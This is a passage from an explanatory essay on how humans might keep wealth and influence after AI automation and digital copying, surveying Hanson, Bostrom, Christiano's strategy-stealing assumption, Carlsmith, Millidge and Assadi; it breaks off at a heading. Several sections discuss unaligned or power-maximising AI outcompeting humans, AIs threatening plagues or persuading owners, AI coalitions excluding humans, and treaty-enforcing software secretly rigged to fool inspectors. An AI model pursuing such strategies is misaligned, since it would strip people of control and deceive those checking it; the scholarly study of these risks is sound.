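Owning capital partly makes up for lost wages in these models, but the people who lose those wages may not receive the gains. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) finds that a household with few skills but considerable wealth is partly protected because it receives some of the profit from replacing workers. Foreign investors' share of that profit leaves the country.

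Trammell describes how unequal the outcome could be. If machines can produce every good or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant, he expects capital's share of income to rise towards 100%. That share has historically been between 20 and 40% in rich countries. Wages might still be high in absolute terms, as long as resources remained plentiful.

Income inequality would then follow wealth inequality. The usual measure of both is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If all Americans held their wealth in the same index fund, full automation would raise the income Gini to about 0.75. But the richest 1% own 54% of the public shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. Trammell suggests the income Gini could settle at around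 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return and paid the same tax rate. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

*Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell, accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but doubts that the distribution of wealth among humans would be the main problem in such a world. The calculation assumes a working human government and AI systems that leave human property alone.

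### Hanson's advice and the agreement of 2011

Hanson made the hopeful case in the same 1994 essay that predicts human decline. He argued that most people who weren't emulations could "stop working, yet get richer and richer". This required them to own roughly the same mix of assets as everyone else, including shares in firms that lend to emulations. It also required a large part of emulations' wages to go towards repaying those loans.

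The mix of wages and shares matters because most people's largest asset is their ability to work. Suppose a woman's future wages are worth $600,000 today and she has $400,000 in shares. If copying AI agents cuts the value of her wages by 90%, her shares must rise to 2.35 times their former value for her to break even. If her wages are instead worth $900,000 and her shares $100,000, the shares must rise to 9.1 times their former value. If she has no shares, she can't break even.

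Hanson therefore advised people to diversify into mutual funds and real estate, and to look for ways to trade part of their future wages for other assets. He advised anyone who couldn't do this to save more. He thought the same strategy would suit a world in which AI arrived before emulations. People have to sell their future wages early, since nobody will pay much for them once copying has begun.

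He also warned that lenders need legal ways to make emulations repay, such as lending to a whole family of copies or refusing credit to all of them if one deliberately defaults. He added that tax laws that encourage people to put everything into a house would leave those people exposed. Trammell makes a stronger case against relying on houses. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making computers, robots or energy. The price of a median American home would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might have room for solar panels.

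Lending for new copies ends at saturation, so people who followed Hanson's advice would have to invest their profits in scarce resources before then to stay rich.

In a May 2011 Econlib post, Caplan reported that he and Hanson almost completely agreed about human living standards. Wages for humans and robots would fall to subsistence because machines would be cheap and nearly perfect substitutes for people. Humans would still consume far more than the minimum because they would also own land, capital and vast numbers of robots, while robots would have only their wages. Caplan's slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon argued that growing populations make people richer because more people produce more ideas. Hanson's wording was more cautious than Caplan's: he said that the tiny fraction of future humans who weren't robots "might well manage" to keep a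 high average standard of living.

Humans could be wealthy on average while many of them face hardship. One reader of the post thought that people who owned enough land for food and housing would be fine, but that "exorbitant" would be too mild a word for the rent everyone else would pay. In Ricardo's account, landlords gain from crowding because it raises rents, and human tenants would have to pay those higher rents just as digital ones would.

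### Bostrom's conditions

According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 17*, chapter 11 of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* considers a world with little regulation, strong protection of property and the rapid arrival of cheap substitutes for human workers. In this scenario, capital, including AI, earns all the income, and humans who own some capital become very wealthy.

Bostrom attaches three further conditions. The human population must not grow faster than its wealth. New people must get their starting wealth from their parents and not from a common pool, because those who reproduced fastest would gain most from a pool and their offspring could eventually exhaust it. Humans must also earn returns as high as machines do. He thinks they may not, since an agent with both skill and money can often invest better than one with money alone. A human with a perfectly loyal AI manager wouldn't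 have this disadvantage, but otherwise Bostrom expects the machines' fraction of the economy to approach 100%. The condition about returns matters most after saturation, when growth no longer makes up for a falling share.

### People who own nothing

Many people would be owners for the first time. The Stone Center (2025), a New York research centre that studies inequality, reports that more than half of households in rich Western countries receive no income from financial assets. Trammell says that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or have more debts than assets, and that 42% owned no shares in 2022. If human wages fell below what a person needs to live, these people would depend on pensions, gifts, public support or customers who preferred human workers.

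Bostrom thinks such customers might be numerous. He compares human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s as cars and tractors replaced them. The number later recovered to nearly 10 million because richer Americans took up riding for pleasure. In the same way, rich humans might pay extra for human artists, athletes and companions. *Superintelligence 17* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who similarly expects that wealthy people who work well with machines would employ others as coaches, persuaders and personal servants.

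The pay could still be low. If a tenth of humanity owned everything and spent 5% of its income on human services, the other nine tenths would each receive about one 180th of an owner's income. That might be a comfortable living if the owners were extraordinarily rich, but not if land rents had made food and housing very expensive.

Spreading ownership more widely would address the problem directly. The economist Thomas Piketty remarks in *Capital* that if everyone owned an equal share of capital, hardly anyone would care how income was divided between wages and profits. *Superintelligence 17* quotes a proposal for governments to give each citizen a portfolio of shares at age 18, which they could not sell for a set period. This would help people born without property, but it would also create a common pool of the kind Bostrom warns about. If each new digital agent counted as a citizen, copying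 could exhaust the fund almost at once. Limiting the grants to biological humans would slow new claims to the rate of human births.

### Heirs who divide an estate

A rich family can become poor by having many children. Trammell argues that in a fully automated economy, parents' wealth per child and the fraction of it they passed on would determine how rich their children became. Talent and education would no longer let a poor heir catch up, and a family that spent its fortune could practically never rebuild it.

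If total wealth has stopped growing and every couple among the owners has four children, each of whom marries someone equally rich, inherited wealth per person halves each generation. After five generations, each heir has one thirty-second of the original holding. With two children per couple, wealth per person stays the same. Parents could leave everything to one child, as many aristocratic families did, but the other children would join the people who own nothing.

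Bostrom makes the same point with a model of clans that choose their own policies. Some spend their endowment and fall into poverty, while others invest but reproduce without limit until their members are barely surviving. A third kind keeps its numbers growing more slowly than its capital, so its members get richer. After saturation, a clan following this third policy would have to keep its numbers constant or let them fall. This favours non-copying humans only if they have small families.

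### Two ways of being outcompeted

Whether humans have succeeded if they end up as a small minority of owners depends partly on what it means to lose a competition. In his 2004 paper, Bostrom distinguished two meanings. A group can lose its resources to competitors until it dies out, as usually happens in nature. Or it can survive indefinitely, perhaps "in undiminished numbers", while its shares of the population and the wealth keep shrinking. He was writing about what he called eudaemonic agents, which remain conscious and have interests beyond work, but the distinction applies equally to humans who don't copy themselves.

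When total wealth is fixed, the second outcome is possible only if the human fraction levels off above zero or people can live on less and less.

Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt that a free market would protect such a group. The first is that enforcement of property rights may be imperfect, and more productive agents could gain from theft or from laws written in their favour. Even perfect enforcement would protect only what somebody already owns. Resources in space have no owners yet, and Bostrom expected the most efficient competitors to reach them first. Humans could therefore keep all the land on Earth and become no poorer, while their share of all resources shrank to almost nothing.

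His second reason is that values change. Some descendants of non-copiers will decide to copy themselves and take their inheritance with them. If 1% of the group's wealth leaves this way each generation and none comes back, 37% remains after 100 generations, or about 3,000 years. The period after saturation could last far longer than that.

The third is a free-rider problem. Many people may want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, but each can leave others to pay for them. This is less of a problem for human landowners, who have a selfish reason to pay for their own survival and usually care about their children's survival too.

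Bostrom didn't think extinction was certain even if property rights broke down. Unlike species competing for a habitat, agents can form alliances, and advanced ones might be able to prove that they had permanently bound themselves to an agreement. Some eudaemonic agents could then bargain for a place in the coalition that eventually won and be safe from then on. Human owners would have the most bargaining power while they still held land or energy that a coalition needed.

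## The view that humans can match any replicator through AI that serves them

Bostrom expected machines to earn higher returns than human owners, except when a human has a perfectly loyal AI manager. Some writers on AI safety have turned that exception into a position of its own. On this view, a person who never copies herself can own AI agents that copy themselves. If those agents work, invest and multiply as well as any rival lineage of copies, and all their gains belong to her, she need not lose wealth or influence.

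Suppose a woman and an independent lineage of AI copies each start with 1,000 machines. The lineage runs one copy of itself on each machine, buys more machines with the profits and grows by 5% a year. The woman's agents run equally good software and make the same investments in her name. After 50 years, she and the lineage each own about 11,500 machines. She still owns half of the machines, even though she is one person among some 23,000 digital agents.

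A human's AI agents can do more for her than title deeds can do for a landlord. They can sell factories and buy energy sites before prices rise, argue her case when legislators rewrite property law, and race for resources in space that nobody owns yet. Weak property rights and unclaimed resources, both of which worried Bostrom, are smaller problems for someone with capable agents. Her position depends on whether the agents are loyal and whether serving a human puts them at a disadvantage.

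### The guard and the sleeping children

In a talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values are about. For example, when parents hire a guard to protect their children at night, the parents supply the values, the guard supplies the labour, and the children are what the parents value. If the guard is good, the family isn't an easy target even though the children can't fight.

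Carlsmith thinks human labour will become uncompetitive at almost everything, and he doubts that a lasting taste for human priests and poets would change much. But a person with no marketable skills can still direct highly competitive labour, as the parents do, so human interests need not lose out when human labour loses its market value. This is easy to miss because most people today work to support themselves, so one person fills all three roles.

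Carlsmith called this picture strange and questioned whether values can be separated from minds so neatly. He pointed out two disadvantages that could remain. First, training an AI to pursue its owner's goals may be harder than training it to pursue something easy to measure, such as clicks. Second, some goals by their nature rule out actions that would bring more power. He concentrated on the second disadvantage, because better engineering would not remove it.

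### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines that humans control 99% of the world's resources and that unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with what people want, controls 1%. He asks whether humans could then expect to decide how at least 99% of the universe's resources are eventually used. They could if, for every strategy the AI might use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources had an equivalent strategy that worked about as well. Christiano calls this condition the strategy-stealing assumption, a name that comes from mathematical proofs about games.

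Christiano says the influence must be "flexible", so that people can decide later what to do with it. People don't yet know what they want in the very long run, and the assumption would be of little use if they had to work that out first.

The assumption is most plausible for making money and gathering resources. An aligned AI can do the same things as an unaligned one, except that the money goes to the people it serves. Christiano also argues that, apart from causing extinction, people today can do little to change the total resources that will eventually be available, because the total depends mostly on distant stars, but they can change how much weight different preferences carry. If he is right, the long-run future depends mostly on how resources are divided, even before growth ends.

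The 99% follows from the assumption by symmetry. The humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group is as good at gaining influence as the AI is, nothing distinguishes the 100 competitors, so each can expect 1% of the total, and the humans together can expect 99%.

Christiano takes this argument from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* (2017). In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a share, no share is negative, and the shares add up to 1. The game is symmetric if the shares depend only on what the players do and not on who they are. Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can secure an expected share of at least

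(k − 1) / k

however the unknown facts about the world turn out. In Christiano's example k is 100. The majority forms 99 teams, each as large as the opposing coalition, and each team independently chooses its actions by the opponents' method. By symmetry, all 100 teams have the same expected share. The teams need not coordinate with one another, so the majority doesn't have to keep a joint plan secret from spies.

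To match its opponents, the group has to know their method, and Taylor points out that copying a method is harder in real life than in the game. The best way to gain resources depends on where someone is and what they already have, so a human group would have to adapt its rival's strategy to its own circumstances. Taylor found no obvious general way to do this.

The guarantee also gets weaker as the majority shrinks. A coalition with 60% of the players is guaranteed only half of the total, and one with less than half of the players is guaranteed nothing. A game devised by readers of Taylor's proof shows how a majority can do badly. Five people each pick red or blue, and everyone in the larger group pays a dollar into a pot that the smaller group divides. Two allies agree to pick different colours. If the other three all pick blue, the allies gain $3 between them. If two pick blue and one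 picks red, the allies still gain 50 cents. Two of the three can also agree to pick different colours, but then each pair gains 50 cents and the third person loses a dollar.

Taylor herself describes a game in which the majority takes nearly everything. Each player names a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who name the most popular number divide the prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number can expect at least 99.9% of the prize, because an outsider has one chance in a thousand of guessing it. Some political contests resemble this game. If digital agents had votes and formed the majority, they could agree on rules that left humans with almost nothing, and humans could not copy that strategy because they would lack the votes.

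Christiano accepts this limit. A group can favour partners who share its values, and a majority can copy a minority that does so, but a minority gains much less by copying a majority. His symmetry argument works only if equal amounts of resources count as equal players. It is therefore most useful to humans who begin with most of the wealth and live under institutions that give weight to wealth. Taylor's theorem would guarantee nothing to humans who held only 20% at saturation, although their agents might be as capable as anyone else's.

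He doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, only that it is close enough to be a good starting point. He lists eleven ways it could fail and considers the failure of alignment the most important. If people can build clever AI but can't make it serve them, building it is a good strategy only for someone whose goals happen to match the AI's. This failure would be fatal both before and after saturation.

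### Selection for patience

Hanson expected selection to favour lineages that accumulate wealth, and thought this would slowly change what most minds want. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, starts from a similar idea but is more hopeful. Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. The altruist would be foolish to start making people happy while the other expanded unopposed. She would work just as hard to gather resources, or form an alliance to stop him, and spend her share on happiness later. If both plan well, selection does not favour either aim over the other.

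Evolution has not worked this way so far, and Christiano gives two reasons. Animals don't plan for distant goals, so the ones that multiplied were those with immediate urges to eat, mate and defend territory. Parents also can't reliably pass on their values. Human organizations have a similar problem, since a foundation must keep hiring new staff to last, and their views slowly pull it back towards those of the general population. AI could remove both obstacles if it can plan over centuries and its makers can set the values of its successors.

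Christiano argues that selection favours patience under those conditions. Patient investors accumulate more, and people who care about the government a century from now will use their political influence to shape it. After a thousand years, the most influential people would be those who cared at the start about what happens after a thousand years. He called this "one of the most solid features of an uncertain future".

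The argument applies to only some human values. Christiano expects people's preferences about their own near future, which make up most of what people want today, to lose almost all their influence. If a woman tells her agents to give her a pleasant life and ignore everything after her death, they have no reason to preserve her share. She could keep it by asking them to save the wealth for her grandchildren, for art or for almost any other lasting purpose.

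A commenter on the post objected that AI with stable long-range goals might be too inefficient to survive against other designs. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it won an irreversible victory first. He agreed that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence. He thought people would probably handle that transition well, but put the probability only somewhere above 50%.

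Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, tests the argument with the replicator equation, which biologists use to track competing types in a population. It has the same form as the earlier formula for shares of wealth, with rates of spreading in place of growth rates. In Crawford's starting population, 1% of people care about the far future and roughly share Christiano's values, while everyone else thinks only about the short term. If the far-sighted group spreads at a rate of 1.5 and the others at a rate of 1, the far-sighted group makes up about 60% of the population after ten periods.

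He then adds fanatics, who care just as much about the far future but want something terrible. They begin at 0.2% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.8. Between five and six periods in, they overtake the decent far-sighted group, when each has about 11%. The decent group peaks at just over 20% and then declines towards zero. Crawford admits that no group is likely to keep a constant advantage for so long. He argues that patience alone can't determine which patient group wins.

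He also doubts that patient people will reliably beat impatient ones. People who care about the distant future, and know how uncertain it is, may hesitate to do anything irreversible, while people with short-term aims may redesign an institution for immediate advantage and unintentionally shape the next century.

Both problems could continue after saturation, because ideas can spread by persuasion among a fixed number of people. Human owners could keep all their property while their heirs adopted somebody else's goals. Saturation does end the easiest way to benefit from patience, which is investing in growth. After that, a patient group can add to its property only if impatient people sell or if it takes property by force.

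### Values that spend nothing on anything else

Carlsmith's hardest case is an agent that treats growth and control of resources as the goal itself. He called such values "locust-like", although he said during questions after the talk that he regretted the word. An agent with these power-maximising values never has to stop expanding, whereas most agents gather resources to do something with them. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips, for example, must eventually stop expanding and make them.

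Suppose burning all the fuel in one galaxy would let a fleet reach the next galaxy 1% faster. People who hoped to live in the first galaxy would refuse, and so would the paperclip maker, but the power-maximiser would burn the fuel. AI agents serving humans could copy this strategy only by destroying what their owners wanted. They also couldn't negotiate a slower race, as they could with the paperclip maker, because the power-maximiser doesn't regard the burning as a loss.

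Humans may lose very little ground in such a race, though the amount is uncertain. Their probes could expand at nearly full speed and put off using resources for anything else until no unclaimed galaxies remained within reach. The instructions to do so would take up hardly any room. If they slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. Because the universe is expanding, most distant galaxies are already out of reach, so a small lead has limited time to grow. Burning whole galaxies for speed could give the power-maximiser a larger lead if it worked, but it would also leave it with less when the race ended.

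Once everything has been claimed, the advantage in the race to claim it disappears, and the remaining danger is war. If defending a star system takes far fewer resources than attacking it, human owners can keep a modest force and use the rest as they please. If attacking takes few resources, they must match whatever the power-maximiser puts into weapons for as long as it keeps arming, and it has nothing else it would rather do with its resources. Long distances should favour defenders, but large, fragile structures could be easy targets. Carlsmith said people often tell him they are confident that defence will win, and their confidence surprised him.

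Human owners would also spend part of their wealth on living well. Christiano treats this mainly as a one-time loss of influence, which a majority could partly recover by taxing those who save more.

### Bodies that need protection

Keeping people alive takes resources that a pure software lineage doesn't need. Energy is a small part of this. Supplying ten billion people with ten kilowatts each, roughly what Americans use now, would take less than a tenth of one percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The larger requirement is a habitable planet. People need a breathable atmosphere and a mild climate, so no one's agents can cover Earth with machinery that makes it too hot to live on. This requirement would continue after saturation and might matter more then, because Earth's unused energy and sites would be among the few things anyone could still gain. It would not by itself keep reducing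 the human share, as long as humans could pay for it out of their income.

Threats are a more serious problem than the upkeep of humans. Christiano points out that an AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems people depend on. Humans could threaten the AI's power plants and chip factories in return. But an AI that serves a person has to keep her alive to learn what she wants, while an AI with a fixed goal stores its goal in memory.

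An attacker could also persuade the owner instead of harming her. If her agents do whatever she wants, whoever persuades her controls everything they own. She could protect herself by talking to others only under strict supervision, but Christiano suspects that many people would find this unacceptable. As a last resort, humans could go into cold storage and wake up later. He thinks this would work but that most people would hate a world that required it.

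A small group can also gain by threatening everyone. In Christiano's example, 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they receive half of it. The other 99% can't copy the strategy, because they have too much to lose. Taylor's theorem doesn't cover this case, since it assumes the total is fixed and nobody can destroy any of it. Christiano had no firm view on how serious the problem was, but said it could be a big deal. All these threats remain after saturation. They might become more common, because an ambitious group could no longer get richer by building something new.

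### Scruples

Some people won't lie, steal or hurt anyone to get ahead, and wouldn't want their agents to either. A rival without such scruples has more strategies to choose from. Carlsmith mentions that the most competitive methods might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. For example, an owner who forbids her agents to create conscious copies in the morning and delete them at night may pay more for the same work than an owner who allows it. Carlsmith adds that free societies have competed well for about a century, which is a short trial given the range of political systems that advanced AI could make possible.

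Christiano conceded that strong scruples about how to acquire resources probably break the strategy-stealing assumption, unless the majority agrees to crush anyone unscrupulous. But he thought the overall effect would be small, because most of what people want in the short run is compatible with getting rich and defending themselves.

Saturation changes this problem in two ways. During growth, an honest group can become rich by creating new wealth, even if its neighbour cheats. After growth ends, one group's gain in property is another's loss, so more of the ways to get ahead involve fraud or force. But an owner who only wants to keep what she has doesn't need to cheat. Her scruples put her at little disadvantage if courts and defences work, though if they fail, she could lose everything by refusing to retaliate.

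### Agents that obey mistaken owners

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a different objection in the discussion below Christiano's 2019 post. Christiano wanted AI to be corrigible, meaning it keeps its user informed and in control and accepts correction. He had described such an AI as serving its user's short-term preferences. Wei Dai thought this would put humans at a permanent disadvantage, because people make mistakes about their own interests, and an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that plans centuries ahead for its own purposes. Some good strategies may also be too subtle for a human to understand, which makes them hard to approve and therefore hard to copy.

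Christiano replied that he meant something closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", not an order such as "start a car company". An AI told to acquire influence in this way could use strategies its owner would never have thought of, while leaving the owner in charge of the results.

Wei Dai answered that Christiano had earlier described much narrower preferences, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected Christiano of using "preferences" in the narrow sense when arguing that the AI would be safe and in the broad sense when arguing that it could compete. Christiano said that the narrow examples described components used in training, and that the AI people eventually deployed would learn from a much more capable system, which would know everything an unaligned AI knew about which resources were worth having. By "preferences"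 he meant what the user would want on reflection, even if the user couldn't say so at the time.

This answers the objection about car companies but doesn't fully answer the one about control, because someone still has to work out what the owner would want on reflection. If the AI does this, the owner must trust a judgement she can't check, and if she insists on checking, her agents can do only what she can follow. Christiano himself worried that people would hand resources to an unaligned AI because doing so seemed like a good idea at the time.

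A settled world might be easier for such owners in one respect, because holding land takes less ingenuity than racing to claim it, and an AI could follow a standing order never to sell. But mistakes would be harder to repair. Someone who loses half her wealth in an economy growing at 5% a year can recover it in about 14 years if her remaining assets grow at the same rate and she spends none of the gains. After saturation, she would have to get it back from its new owners.

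### Whether competition could produce familiar values anyway

All these arguments assume that human values survive because somebody deliberately builds them into loyal agents. Beren Millidge, whose earlier essay compared human owners to feudal aristocrats, asked in a December 2025 talk in San Diego whether competition among many AIs might produce recognisable values by itself, as it did among our ancestors.

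Millidge began with plankton. Many kinds coexist in a fairly uniform ocean, even though severe competition might be expected to leave only a single perfect one. An organism has limited energy, so it can't be good at everything, and each species creates opportunities for others. When one type becomes common, rivals that specialise in exploiting it also do well, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Millidge compared this to weaker powers uniting against a strong one.

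He then argued that kindness, friendship and anger at cheats are products of competition too. A group whose members help one another can beat a collection of loners, but only if it can punish members who take without giving. In his view, many human values are rules of thumb for keeping cooperation going. He thought similar values could develop among AIs under certain conditions:

- Agents have roughly equal power, so that no one can ignore a coalition.
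- They can gain from trading with one another.
- They remember how others behaved, and they can communicate well enough to make agreements.
- Cheating is possible, but the group can deter it.
- Calculating the best moment to betray an ally costs too much, so agents follow general rules instead.

Millidge named several ways AIs might not meet these conditions. One AI could become far stronger than the rest. AIs might read each other's thoughts so well that cheating was impossible, leaving the values that guard against it with no function. Two AIs could merge instead of trading. A very capable AI might work out every decision from scratch and cooperate without having anything a philosopher would call a value.

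Saturation would make the condition about trade somewhat harder to meet. Trade can still benefit both sides when total resources are fixed, because one may want sunlight and the other cold places to run computers. But if many agents want the same energy for the same purpose, they have less to offer one another.

Readers of the transcript raised a more basic problem. One pointed out that AIs could have trust, reputation and coalitions without including humans, as corporations already make agreements with one another. Another argued that cooperation for advantage isn't friendship, because a strategic agent will drop an ally when the alliance stops being useful. Millidge replied that he thought competition could produce goodness, not that it always would, and accepted that cooperation among AIs "doesn't have to involve humans". His theory therefore gives some reason to expect that a competitive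 world would contain something people might admire, but little reason to expect that people would own much of that world.

### Alone or in an alliance

The symmetry argument compares groups of equal size, but an ordinary person has far fewer resources than a large copy lineage. If ten billion people shared 99% of the world's wealth equally, about 100 million of them would have to combine to match a lineage that held 1%. Members of the lineage share the same values and can agree quickly, while the 100 million humans would quarrel even with excellent agents negotiating for them. Christiano lists this among the ways his argument could fail, because a united AI coalition might become more efficient than 99 divided human ones. He suggests that people could divide the gains by agreed rules or hold lotteries in which the winner controls the combined resources, but both need a fair amount of trust.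 The advantage of unity would persist after saturation wherever a large group can defend itself or run its machines more efficiently than a small one.

In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson argues that nations, religions, firms and families have long competed to make the future resemble themselves, but that individuals who want to influence the distant future often plan as though nobody else were trying to. A person who acts alone has to expect rivals to undermine her plans, whereas one who joins a strong alliance and works for its long-run success gains the trust and support of its other members. People also seem to find it easier to stay committed to a side in a contest than to the good of the world.

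The value of this advice depends on the alliances available, and Hanson notes that existing ones save surprisingly little. Financial returns have long been well above economic growth rates, so an alliance that planned far ahead could have bought future influence cheaply. He offers three explanations. Human genes may still control culture and bias it toward the short term. Alliances may have learned not to trust humans with long plans or large reserves, since people plan badly and steal. Or cultures may not yet have found a general method of long-term planning, although they manage it in special cases such as spreading a religion. He leans towards the last explanation.

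In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson predicts that competition will eventually produce organizations that plan well over long periods, and that they will dominate. This is close to Christiano's argument about patience, but Hanson is less sure that the patient organizations will belong to people. If ordinary humans can't learn to take a long view, he suggests freeing some organizations from tight human control and letting selection improve them. He admits that he is uneasy about powerful organizations with preferences unlike those of living humans. Such an organization might prosper without benefiting the people who joined it or their descendants.

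For that reason, humans would do better to join early, as with the coalitions Bostrom described. They also may not need to match their rivals at all. Christiano observes that a majority "can simply stop a minority from doing something bad", and humans and their agents could forbid the strategies they are unwilling to copy. However, Carlsmith warns that the power to enforce such a ban would be frightening in itself.

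## The view that copying must be limited by common rules

A ban on ruthless strategies protects people only if it applies everywhere. Suppose one country limits copying and keeps the wage at $3 a day, while its neighbour lets copying continue until the wage falls to $1. Employers move their work to the neighbour, whose economy and army then grow faster. The first country must either drop its limit or rely on the neighbour's goodwill. Some writers conclude that only common rules that bind every country and every copy lineage can stop the human share from shrinking.

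### A single decision-maker

In his 2004 paper on human evolution, Bostrom considered what humanity could do if competition favoured minds that nobody wanted to inherit the world. Preventing such minds from ever appearing would be difficult, because even one could multiply. The alternative was to change the fitness function, which is how an agent's traits affect the number of copies it leaves. He argued that under some conditions only this would work, and that only a singleton, an authority with no superior or equal, could make the change.

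*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) includes taxation and the allocation of territory among a singleton's powers, and both could change which traits succeed. Suppose total wealth has stopped growing, and a lineage that never rests owns half of it. People who spend some of their time on music and friendship own the other half. The lineage's wealth grows by 1% a year at their expense. A yearly tax of about 1% on that wealth, paid to the others, would hold both shares steady. The lineage could still work as hard as it liked, but the others would no longer lose property by taking time off. If one country imposed the tax alone, the lineage would move its assets abroad, but under a singleton it would have nowhere to move them.

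A cap on the number of copies would protect the human share of the population, but it would do less for human wealth, because a capped lineage could still save its income and buy land. A more direct rule would reserve part of total wealth for people. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, see a plausible case for giving present-day humanity control of a significant fraction, such as 10%, of all natural resources and wealth.

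A singleton can take forms other than a government that runs everything. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise goes unnoticed. It could even be a moral code whose followers favour one another so consistently that outsiders have a selfish reason to join. Whatever its form, a singleton must be able to defeat any threat to its supremacy, so a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

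Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, because human organization has grown from bands to city-states, nations and international bodies. The trend is weak evidence, since no state has ever ruled the whole world.

### Three conditions

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to leave, die or take up farming. Nobody could have stopped this, because Stone Age people had no way to make a worldwide agreement.

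Assadi names three conditions that could each prevent a repetition: a world government, strong coordination among many independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers.

A world government could form by consent or by conquest. Conquest becomes easier if one country's growth accelerates first. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi notes that a similar jump from 15% could give one country about 95%. Rapid copying of digital workers could produce such a jump. But if several countries started copying at about the same time, none of them might get far enough ahead to conquer the rest.

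Independent powers can sometimes agree on limits without a government over them. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting spots and moved along one each day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. They policed the system themselves. On a larger scale, countries agreed to limit CFCs, which were destroying the ozone layer.

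Such agreements are harder for rivals who distrust one another. Each may know things about its own strength that it can't reveal without weakening itself. Even if they agree on the facts, they may be unable to make binding promises. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they consider giving it 60% of the disputed land. The second may still refuse, because the land would strengthen the first country, which could then demand more. Assadi suggests that countries could leave large deposits with a third party and forfeit them if they broke the treaty.

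Alanya's system also had the advantage that every fisher wanted there to be fish the following year. A treaty on copying might lack such a shared interest. Ordinary lineages might welcome a pact that spared them a wasteful race, but power-maximisers would refuse it, so the others would have to restrain them by force.

If defence is much easier than attack, nobody has to agree to common rules. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers lacked the ships to reach them. A human enclave with equally secure borders could ignore the lineages outside and keep its land, though its share of everything else might shrink. Assadi points out that the expansion of the universe will eventually cut groups of galaxies off from one another, but this will take tens of billions of years.

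He turns the three conditions into a minimum probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions are not met. Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance must put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more. To get below 1%, they must be nearly 80% confident that each condition will be met. Assadi gives no estimate of his own and only wants to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility.

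The formula gives a minimum because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. It also assumes that there is no fourth way to avoid an evolutionary future. Christiano's argument about patience suggests one, because if agents with human values compete as well as any others, competition can continue without changing what people eventually get. Assadi doesn't define an evolutionary future as bad, and rulers who did choose the future could choose one with hardly any humans in it.

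### Looking inside computers

A limit on copying digital agents is harder to check than a limit on births, because a copy can run in a locked building without anyone outside noticing. Bostrom and Shulman therefore argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of running a digital mind, including privately owned computers. They want this partly to protect the digital minds, whom an owner could otherwise copy, imprison or mistreat in secret.

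Bostrom and Shulman suggest a way to search a computer without destroying its owner's privacy. A digital inspector would have full access to the machine, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memory of everything else. Its source code would be public, so that anyone could check what it did. Bostrom and Shulman admit that wider use of cryptography could also make some things easier to hide. Hanson also warned, in 1994, that covert copying might continue even under a world government.

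More efficient software would make inspection harder. If the power needed to run an agent fell as fast as the price of AI performance, about 13-fold a year, a workforce of agents that fills a gigawatt data centre today would need about 77 megawatts after one year and less than half a megawatt after three. Satellites can find a gigawatt data centre, but a half-megawatt one would fit in an ordinary commercial building. An inspection system that covered only the largest sites would soon miss most of the places where copies could run.

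Countries would also need to trust the inspectors. Assadi, as well as Bostrom and Shulman, discusses a proposal for a "treaty bot", an AI that rivals build together to enforce their agreement. One side could hide a flaw in it. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers write code that looks harmless to experts but secretly misbehaves. The 2015 contest used a disarmament scenario in which software compared an object with a real warhead and reported whether they matched. The winning program secretly changed how much of the data it analysed, so that an object containing very little nuclear material would pass as a warhead and a country could get credit for dismantling warheads it still had.

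Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled side could design the bot and the more skilled side inspect it. This removes the risk that the more skilled side will hide something in the bot, but it works only if the less skilled side can build a capable enough one. Some futurists expect advanced AIs to prove their good faith by showing one another their code. Assadi doubts this, because the inner workings of a trained neural network may be nearly as opaque to the network itself as our brains are to us.

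### Copies that sacrifice themselves

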